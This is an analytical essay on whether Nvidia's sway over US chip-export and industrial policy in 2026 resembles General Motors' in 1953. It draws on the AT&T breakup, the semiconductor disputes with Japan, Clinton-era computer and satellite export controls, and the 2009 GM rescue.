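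Greene criticised the Defense Department's staff for directly helping a company that their own government was suing, but he did not blame AT&T for answering questions about its own network. He still admitted the study as evidence, because the department had held the same opinion since at least 1956 and would have expressed it without AT&T's help. But he gave the study less weight than he would have given an independent one. This was sensible, since AT&T would have called a breakup dangerous whether or not it was.

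William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, refused to drop the case. He had vowed to "litigate it to the eyeballs", according to Time's *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases with A T & T and IBM*. The Attorney General had once been a director of an AT&T subsidiary and had stepped aside from the case, so nobody at the Justice Department could overrule Baxter. Reagan could have overruled him but did not.

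AT&T agreed to a breakup in January 1982. It gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies in 1984, and kept Western Electric, Bell Laboratories and the long-distance business. It could also now sell computers, which the 1956 settlement had prevented. Many newspapers called the agreement a victory for AT&T because it had kept its most profitable parts. The agreement addressed the Pentagon's worry by letting the regional companies work together on national security and emergencies, which was much simpler than keeping the monopoly whole.

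The breakup was good for innovation. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patents in AT&T's fields with patents in similar fields where it had not been active. Patenting in AT&T's fields rose by 19 per cent relative to the others (margin of error 7 to 31 per cent). Patenting by AT&T and its former subsidiaries fell by about 24 per cent, but other companies more than made up the difference, and AT&T and its former subsidiaries still produced as many important inventions as before. The local Bell companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 but only 58 per cent in 1986, so they had evidently been buying a lot of equipment from it that they did not prefer.

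AT&T correctly warned that some telephone users would lose from its breakup. Once long-distance calls no longer subsidised local ones, households paid more for local service, and customers told researchers that they were less satisfied with it. The country still gained from the breakup overall.

### Chip makers and Japan

Commerce officials had argued unsuccessfully for saving AT&T to compete with Japan, but chip makers soon made a similar appeal with more success. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies were overtaking American ones in world chip sales, and in 1985 Intel stopped making memory chips, its original business. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained to the government that Japan kept its market closed. Several companies also accused Japanese competitors of dumping, or selling chips below cost. They argued that computers and weapons both depended on chips, so the country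 needed to keep the industry.

Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel and one of the inventors of the integrated circuit, often made this case in Washington. The industry also had allies at the Pentagon. In February 1987, a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Defense Secretary, warned that American weapons would soon depend on foreign chips.

In September 1986 the United States and Japan signed an agreement on chips. The Commerce Department set a minimum price for each Japanese producer, based on that company's costs plus a profit. In a side letter, Japan acknowledged the American industry's hope that foreign companies would have a fifth of the Japanese market within five years. Reagan decided that Japan was not keeping its promises, and in April 1987 he put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods.

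The price floors helped the few American companies that still made memory chips, such as Micron, but hurt the larger number of American companies that bought them. Prices rose sharply in 1988, and Apple raised the price of its computers that autumn, blaming the cost of memory. Japanese producers kept much of the extra money. High prices also made it easier for Samsung and other Korean companies to enter the market and compete with American producers. In 1989 the heads of the main American computer companies formed their own lobbying group, the Computer Systems Policy Project. It persuaded the chip makers that the next agreement, in 1991, should drop the price floors.

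The promise about market share worked better. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market rose from less than a tenth in 1986 to just over a fifth by the end of 1992. Some of this growth might have happened anyway, because Japanese electronics companies were buying more of the processors in which American companies were strongest.

The industry's other achievement was Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American companies founded in 1987. The Pentagon gave it about $100 million a year, and the members contributed about as much. Noyce became its first chief executive. The members had planned to develop manufacturing methods together but did not want to share their secrets with competitors, so Sematech spent more and more of its money to help American companies that made chip-making equipment.

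There is some evidence that Sematech helped. By 1993 it had met its main technical goal of making advanced chips with American equipment alone, and that year American companies regained the lead in world chip sales. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared members' research spending with that of other American chip companies in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), and found that membership reduced spending by about 9 per cent, or $300 million a year in total. The most likely reason is that members stopped paying separately for the same research. If so, Sematech saved them much more than it cost the government.

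But if Sematech saved its members so much, they had a good reason to pay for it themselves, and they did after 1996, when federal funding ended at their request. Government money may have been needed only to get competitors to start working together. Most of the industry's recovery also had other causes. Intel had moved into processors, Korean companies were taking the memory market from Japan, and Japan's economy was in trouble. T. J. Rodgers, who ran Cypress, a smaller chip maker, objected that the consortium used public money to give its large members early access to new equipment. His complaint shows that even a programme that helped the industry could put some American companies at a disadvantage.

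### Computer exports under Clinton

The computer makers who had opposed the price floors also wanted Bill Clinton to loosen Cold War restrictions on exporting powerful computers, which can help design nuclear weapons and break codes. They argued that foreign buyers would soon be able to get similar machines elsewhere, and that American companies needed the sales to pay for research. Huang now makes much the same argument about Nvidia's chips.

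These companies had good access to President Clinton. Several Silicon Valley executives, some of them Republicans, had endorsed him in 1992. In February 1993, a month after taking office, he and Vice President Al Gore visited Silicon Graphics, which made powerful computers for scientists and film studios. That September Clinton wrote personally to its chief executive, Edward McCracken, about his plans to reform export controls.

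The rules measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1994 the administration raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. In January 1996 it began letting American companies sell computers to China, Russia and India without a licence if they were no more powerful than 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers or 2,000 for military ones.

This system relied on sellers to identify their buyers. In 1996 Silicon Graphics sold computers without a licence to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. The company said at the time that it had understood the machines were for environmental research. In 2003 it pleaded guilty to export violations.

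Congress tightened the rules in November 1997. A company had to notify the government before it sold any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to one of about 50 countries, including China and Russia. If any of the departments involved objected within ten days, the company had to apply for a licence. The law also required officials to check on the computers after delivery, and the President to give Congress 180 days' notice before raising the notification limit.

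In *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office, which works for Congress, examined the 1996 decision. The administration had relied on a Stanford University study that predicted computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be impossible to control by 1997. The office found that the study offered little evidence for this prediction. The study also did not assess what countries such as China could do with the machines, which was the main security question.

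The industry was right about where the technology was going. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop computer as so powerful that the government classed it as a weapon. By 2002 George W. Bush had raised the civilian limit for countries such as China to 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the level that had caused the dispute. No government could have kept ordinary office computers from China for long. But the companies had asked for looser controls before computers this powerful were ordinary, and in 1996 a weapons laboratory could still benefit from getting one a few years early.

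### Satellites and Chinese rockets

The two main satellite makers in the dispute of the 1990s were Loral and Hughes. Hughes belonged to General Motors, so Wilson's old company had a direct interest in the outcome. Both satellite makers wanted to use cheap Chinese rockets for their launches. The State Department licensed many of these exports under the same rules as weapons. The companies said this was slow and would drive customers to European manufacturers. They wanted the Commerce Department, which also considers trade, to issue the licences.

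C. Michael Armstrong, the head of Hughes, chaired the council that advised Clinton on exports. Bernard Schwartz, the head of Loral, was one of the Democratic Party's largest donors and had travelled to China with Clinton's Commerce Secretary in 1994. In October 1995 they and other executives wrote to Clinton asking him to move control of satellite exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided that month to keep it at State. The Commerce Department appealed, and Clinton ruled in its favour in March 1996.

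Critics suspected that Schwartz's donations had bought the decision, but nobody proved it. George H. W. Bush had moved export licensing for some satellites to the Commerce Department in 1992, and Clinton had been loosening export controls since his first year in office, so the companies were asking for more of a policy that two presidents had favoured.

The companies' advice on rockets caused more trouble than the satellites did, because advice that makes a space rocket more reliable can also help a country build better missiles. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a Loral satellite crashed seconds after take-off. Insurers wanted an independent review before they would cover further launches, and Loral led it. The review committee sent its findings to the Chinese without a licence. Hughes had also discussed an earlier failure with Chinese engineers.

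In 1998 the House set up a committee under the Republican congressman Christopher Cox to investigate. The Cox report, which all nine members, from both parties, approved that December, concluded that Hughes and Loral had given China missile-related know-how without the licences they needed. Scholars at Stanford later criticised the report for errors and for conclusions that went beyond its evidence. The companies eventually paid large civil settlements. Hughes, which Boeing had bought by then, settled for $32 million.

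Only the Hughes case supported the critics of Clinton's decision, who feared that a department responsible for promoting trade would pay too little attention to missiles. Commerce had licensed the Hughes satellite, and a Commerce official let the company share its findings without consulting the Pentagon's experts. But the State Department had licensed Loral's satellite, so strict licensing had not prevented that transfer.

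In October 1998, before the Cox report came out, Congress passed a law that put all commercial satellites back under the State Department's weapons rules, whoever was buying them. A Canadian or British customer now faced much the same paperwork as an arms buyer. European manufacturers began to advertise satellites with no American parts that needed a licence, and China launched some of them.

According to industry figures, American companies earned nearly two thirds of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue in the late 1990s, but only about two fifths by the mid-2000s. The law does not explain the whole fall, because building two large satellite telephone networks, Iridium and Globalstar, had raised the American share in the late 1990s. Both networks then went bankrupt, and nobody ordered more like them for years. But in a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, companies blamed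 export controls for at least $1 billion in lost sales between 2009 and 2012. Companies have a reason to exaggerate such losses, though the Pentagon and the State Department had concluded in 2012 that most communications satellites did not need such strict controls. Congress let the President relax the rules in 2013 but kept the ban on exports to China.

The satellite makers were therefore right that treating every satellite as a weapon would help their European competitors, but wrong to think they could be trusted to decide what to tell Chinese rocket engineers. Congress could have controlled what they disclosed by requiring a Pentagon monitor at every launch and technical meeting, and it did tighten the monitoring rules in the same law. Because of the wider restrictions, American companies lost sales to friendly countries that had nothing to do with Chinese missiles.

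### When did the companies' interests match the country's?

A company's success was most likely to help the country when other American companies shared in it. Sematech's members paid half its cost and worked on shared problems. AT&T's patents did the most good once anyone could use them. By contrast, Western Electric profited from a market closed to competitors, and the price floors on memory chips made American computer makers pay more. In both cases, the companies described a transfer from other Americans as a benefit to the nation.

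The effect of an export ban depended partly on whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. If a European company was willing to sell China a similar satellite, an American ban would mainly move the sale to Europe. China could not so easily replace American engineers' advice on why its rocket had failed. Availability could also change quickly. A limit of 7,000 MTOPS was worth debating in 1996, but by 2002 it would have covered ordinary office equipment.

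The companies also tended to ask for more than the national interest required. The Pentagon needed a telephone network that would work in an emergency, and the regional companies could provide one without being part of AT&T. The chip industry needed to stop duplicating research, and it could do that without higher memory prices. Officials who accepted that a company was important to the country still had to ask whether a smaller concession would be enough.

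A company's access to officials was a poor guide to whether its requests deserved to succeed. The Pentagon supported AT&T in both 1953 and 1981, each time relying on the company's own material. In 1953 Brownell could arrange a settlement privately, and the public didn't learn how until years later. In 1981 Baxter was willing to resist the rest of the government, and a judge asked who had really written the Pentagon's study. The Tunney Act also required any settlement to pass a public review in Greene's court.

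## How well does the General Motors comparison fit?

Wilson thought General Motors was "too big" for its interests to differ from the country's. Nvidia is also very big, but its size affects Americans more through their investments than through their jobs.

### Jobs, sales and shares

Robert Reich, Bill Clinton's former Secretary of Labor, wrote in 2009 that Wilson had been "only slightly exaggerating". In 1953 General Motors was the largest employer in the United States, with more than 460,000 employees, or about one in every 110 Americans with a job outside farming. Nvidia (2026) reports about 42,000 employees in 38 countries. Even if they all worked in the United States, they would be fewer than one in 3,500 nonfarm workers.

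| Measure | General Motors, 1953 to 1955 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | more than 460,000 | about 42,000 |
| Yearly sales, compared with the US economy | 2.3% | about 1.5% |
| Yearly profit, compared with the US economy | about 0.25% | about 0.8% |
| Market value, compared with the US economy | about 1.5% | about 16% |
| Share of the stock market | about 5% | at least 7% |

Several of these figures are estimates. Nvidia's annual sales and profit are its August to October 2026 figures multiplied by four, compared with an economy of about $32 trillion. Its market value of $5 trillion is from June. General Motors' market value is the price per share of Wilson's holding multiplied by the roughly 87 million shares that existed. Reich puts its sales at 3 per cent of the economy in 1953, which is probably rounded up.

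*Nvidia, Apple And Microsoft Now Represent Over 21% Of The S&P 500* (Prior, 2026) gives only the three companies' combined share. If Nvidia was still the largest of them in October, it made up at least 7 per cent of the index.

Nvidia has less than a tenth as many employees as General Motors had, but relative to the size of the economy, its profit is about three times as large and its market value about ten times as large. In the second quarter of 1954, General Motors earned $236 million on sales of $2.6 billion, Time reported, or 9 cents of profit per dollar of sales. Nvidia earned 56 cents per dollar in its latest results, published in November. More than half of what customers pay Nvidia therefore belongs to its shareholders, whereas most of what customers paid General Motors went to workers, suppliers and taxes.

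Share prices also matter to far more people than they did in Wilson's day. About 4 per cent of Americans owned shares in 1952, while roughly 60 per cent of adults do now, many through pension funds. Most own little, so a rise in Nvidia's price mainly benefits the rich, but a crash would frighten many voters. A president in 1953 would have worried more about layoffs in Michigan than about share prices. Trump told CNBC that he had watched the market fall before he stepped in to get Huang reinstated, and that he was "doing it for the country". Schneider (2026) quotes these remarks in *The Nvidia Debate* and comments that Trump believes the stock market is the economy.

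Nvidia argues that it supports many more jobs than it provides. Its annual report says that building and running AI data centres could create opportunities for hundreds of thousands of electricians, welders and other skilled American workers. Even if it does, many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished, and a data centre using a competitor's chips would need just as many electricians. General Motors also had suppliers and dealers, so counting indirect jobs for both companies would not necessarily close the gap.

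### Government orders and foreign sales

The senators worried about Wilson's shares because the Pentagon bought so much from his company. *Defense Contracts*, a newspaper item from the time, reported that General Motors received 7.2 per cent of all defence contracts over roughly the period of the Korean War, ahead of Boeing with 4.4 per cent. But most of General Motors' sales were still cars and trucks for the public.

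Nvidia depends much less on the American government as a customer. Its largest buyers are technology companies, and its annual report does not identify the government as a major customer. Nvidia reported more than $30 billion in revenue from "sovereign AI", meaning systems for countries that want to run their own AI. This was 14 per cent of its total revenue in the year to January 2026, and much of it presumably came from foreign governments or companies working with them.

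Brands points out that during the Cold War Washington was in effect the only buyer of American weapons and paid for most of the research behind them, so it could largely set the terms. It lacks that leverage over Nvidia, which has spent more than $76.7 billion on research since it was founded. The government's power over Nvidia comes mainly from export licences. An official who favours the company might allow a sale that makes a rival stronger, and the chips would be hard to get back. That mistake would be harder to undo than overpaying General Motors for a tank, a loss taxpayers could absorb.

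General Motors owned carmakers in Britain and Germany, but its workers and customers were mostly American. Nvidia's customers are more spread out, though it is hard to say by how much. *Segment Information*, a table from Nvidia's accounts, shows that companies based outside the United States provided 31 per cent of its revenue in the year to January 2026. In the three months to July the share was 38 per cent (Nvidia, 2026).

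These percentages probably overstate Nvidia's foreign sales. Nvidia classifies revenue by where its direct customer is headquartered, and most of the foreign revenue comes from Taiwan, where manufacturers build servers for other companies, many of them American. Without Taiwan, the foreign share for the three months to July drops to about 10 per cent. Companies based in China and Hong Kong accounted for 8 per cent, or $7.9 billion. Some of that may have been for gaming chips or equipment that Chinese companies use in other countries.

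China's share of Nvidia's revenue has more than halved since the year to January 2025, when it was 19 per cent. Nvidia sells mostly to Americans, as General Motors did. The comparison does not fit the particular sales that Huang has been asking Trump to allow.

### What the two men wanted

When General Motors sold a truck in Ohio, the sale benefited an American buyer and American workers, and no foreign rival was involved. Nvidia's sales to China bring in money for its shareholders and the Treasury, but they also give Chinese developers more computing power. A closer comparison would have been General Motors asking in 1953 to sell truck engines to the Soviet Union, on the ground that Soviet factories would otherwise learn to make their own.

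Wilson's remark about lend-lease to Russia strengthens the contrast, because he thought of General Motors as something America had and Russia lacked. Huang also wants America to keep its lead, but he wants China to build on Nvidia's products. In an interview described by Tews, he presented this as the President's wish too, saying of the Chinese market that "President Trump wants us to regain that share."

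The two men's positions also differ. Wilson was about to become a public official with power over contracts. The Senate could refuse to confirm him, and it used that power to make him sell shares worth about $2.5 million, less than 0.05 per cent of the company. Huang owns between 3 and 4 per cent of Nvidia, worth well over $150 billion when the company is valued at $5 trillion. He sits on an advisory council and holds no office that would require him to sell.

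Hendrickson's question, whether someone could decide against a company for the country's sake, suits the officials who make the decision better than it suits Huang, whose job is to run Nvidia. Trump owns Nvidia shares and decides which chips the company may export, so his position is closer than Huang's to the one the senators would not accept for Wilson.

Huang's real counterpart in the 1950s was Harlow Curtice, who succeeded Wilson as president of General Motors. In January 1954, during a recession, Curtice announced a $1 billion expansion programme. "No depression is in my vision," he said. Reich writes that the company's expansion in that decade was credited with stopping a slump. Curtice presented his company's investment as good news for the whole economy, much as Huang did when he promised to produce up to $500 billion of AI equipment in America. There was some truth in Curtice's claim,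 since $1 billion was about a quarter of 1 per cent of the economy and he was spending when other companies were cutting back.

General Motors also did well without Wilson. In the second quarter of 1954 its sales were 7 per cent below the previous year's record, but its profit was up 47 per cent, partly because a wartime tax on excess profits had ended. Trump said that Huang was too important to lose, comparing his removal to taking Babe Ruth from the New York Yankees. Wilson had said that the company was too big, but he had made no such claim about himself.

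Rahmanan (2026), in *Trump, Nvidia and the inverted Curse of the Bambino*, accepts that such talent is rare but argues that a country has a national security weakness if losing one man would do it serious harm. This is a good reply to Trump because it is strongest if he is right that Huang is irreplaceable. In that case, America's lead in chips depends on the health and judgement of one man in his sixties, and the government should be pressing Nvidia to prepare a successor.

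### The rescue of 2009

The government had a chance to act on Wilson's theory in late 2008, when General Motors was running out of cash and the financial crisis had left almost nobody willing to lend to it. After a rescue bill failed in the Senate, George W. Bush lent the company $13.4 billion. Barack Obama's officials put in much more, and in March 2009 they made its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign as a condition of further help. General Motors filed for bankruptcy in June. The government received about 61 per cent of the new company, and the old shareholders lost nearly everything.

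Reich, writing as General Motors went bankrupt, put the cost to American taxpayers at more than $60 billion. The Treasury ended up investing about $50 billion, sold its last shares by the end of 2013, and lost about $11 billion overall.

The benefit is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The Center for Automotive Research, a Michigan research group with close ties to the industry, calculated in 2013 that the rescue of General Motors had saved 1.2 million jobs, including those at suppliers and in the towns around the factories. By that count, the government lost about $9,000 per job saved. But the center assumed that General Motors would have shut down and forced many suppliers to close too. If private buyers would have kept most of the factories open, and the rescue saved only a tenth as many jobs, the government lost more than $90,000 per job.

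Some critics accept that General Motors needed public money but object to the terms. James Sherk and Todd Zywicki argued in a 2012 paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation that the government had treated the car workers' union far better than an ordinary bankruptcy court would have, and that taxpayers need not have lost anything. Austan Goolsbee and Alan Krueger, economists who had worked on the rescue for Obama, judged it a success in 2015. They had an interest in that verdict, but the case for the rescue is strong even if it saved well below 1.2 million jobs. Unemployment was already close to 10 per cent, and laid-off workers would have struggled to find other work.

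The case for rescuing General Motors in 2009 rested on the damage that its sudden collapse would have done in the middle of a slump, and not only on the company's size. Conversable Economist notes that by 2012 General Motors' sales were only about 1 per cent of the economy, and that Exxon Mobil and Walmart were each about three times as large. Many people who supported the rescue would not have wanted one for either of those companies.

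Nvidia is nowhere near collapse, but it could do a similar kind of damage. Its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, according to secwatch.observer. The larger figure is about ten months of revenue at the current rate. If demand for AI fell sharply, Nvidia would have to pay for parts it could not sell or break its commitments to suppliers. It has also used its financial strength to support its customers, and *The New York Times*, quoted by Sonnenfeld and Henriques, called Nvidia "a central banker for start-ups that needed chips and funding".

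The government intervened in 2009 because General Motors could not pay its bills. It imposed heavy losses on the shareholders and removed the chief executive. Nvidia had just reported a quarterly profit of $65.3 billion when Trump got its chief executive reinstated in November 2026, and its shareholders gained more than a trillion dollars in a day. The 2009 terms discouraged other companies from wanting the same treatment, but the 2026 intervention gave Nvidia's shareholders no such reason to be careful.

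### The case that the comparison misleads

People who use the comparison usually have the slogan in mind, but what Wilson said was more careful. He told the senators that he could decide against General Motors, and then he gave up his shares. It is a little unfair to use his name for officials who have made weaker promises and kept more of their holdings. But the government could still be treating Nvidia's interest as the nation's, whatever Wilson said.

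A more serious objection is that AI companies want different things, so the industry has no single interest that the government could treat as the nation's. Anthropic and Nvidia are on opposite sides over chip sales to China, and Huang told a Stanford class that Amodei's comparison of GPUs to nuclear weapons made no sense, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*. Yet Anthropic is also one of Nvidia's customers, as is Microsoft, which backed the bill that would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones.

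This objection works against the claim that Washington does whatever AI companies want. It is weaker against the claim that Washington does what Nvidia wants, because a government can adopt one company's view and reject its customers' views. Disagreement between companies still helps officials. Anthropic and Microsoft have the knowledge and the motive to point out weaknesses in Nvidia's case, whereas few American companies could have challenged what General Motors told the Pentagon about building tanks.

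The best evidence against the comparison is that Trump often overrules the companies. He restricted the H20, refused to let Blackwell chips go to China and charged 25 per cent on sales of the H200, which he would not have done if he thought Nvidia's interest was always America's. On exports, he seems to believe that Nvidia's success is usually good for the country and that he should decide when it isn't. That is closer to Wilson's actual answer, in which he offered to take any conflict to the President, than to the slogan.

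The comparison fits better for Huang's reinstatement. Trump said Huang's return would be good for both Nvidia and America, and he pressed for it while investigators were still looking into a possible conflict between the two. The power to overrule a company is also useful only to the extent that the person holding it has good judgement. Brands calls the present system "hyper-personalized" and wants permanent bodies with the expertise and authority to oversee AI. Huang mostly had to satisfy Trump, whereas Wilson had to satisfy a committee of senators, several of whom did not believe him.

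### Are there closer matches?

For chip exports, the satellite makers of the 1990s are a much better match than General Motors. Like today's chip companies, they had good access to the President and the support of the Commerce Department, until Congress stepped in, as it may now do with Blackwell chips. The main difference is that satellites were a small industry, so Bill Clinton could disappoint Loral without worrying about the stock market.

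AT&T's Bell System resembles Nvidia more closely than General Motors does in its control of a technology that the government needed and did not fully understand. The Pentagon relied on AT&T for technical advice when it defended the company, and the Commerce Department relied on Nvidia when it asked the company's general counsel about the H200 conditions. In both cases the decision would affect the profits of the company giving the advice. But AT&T was a regulated monopoly that sold almost entirely to Americans and wanted the government not to break it up, while Nvidia has competitors and wants permission to sell abroad.

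General Motors is still the best match for the influence that Nvidia has without asking for anything, though the company fits better as it was in 2009 than as it was under Wilson. In 1953 nobody seriously expected General Motors to fail, and the senators could treat claims about its importance as boasting. By 2009 two presidents, one from each party, had used public money to rescue it because it was so important. No president ever had to consider doing that for the satellite makers or AT&T.
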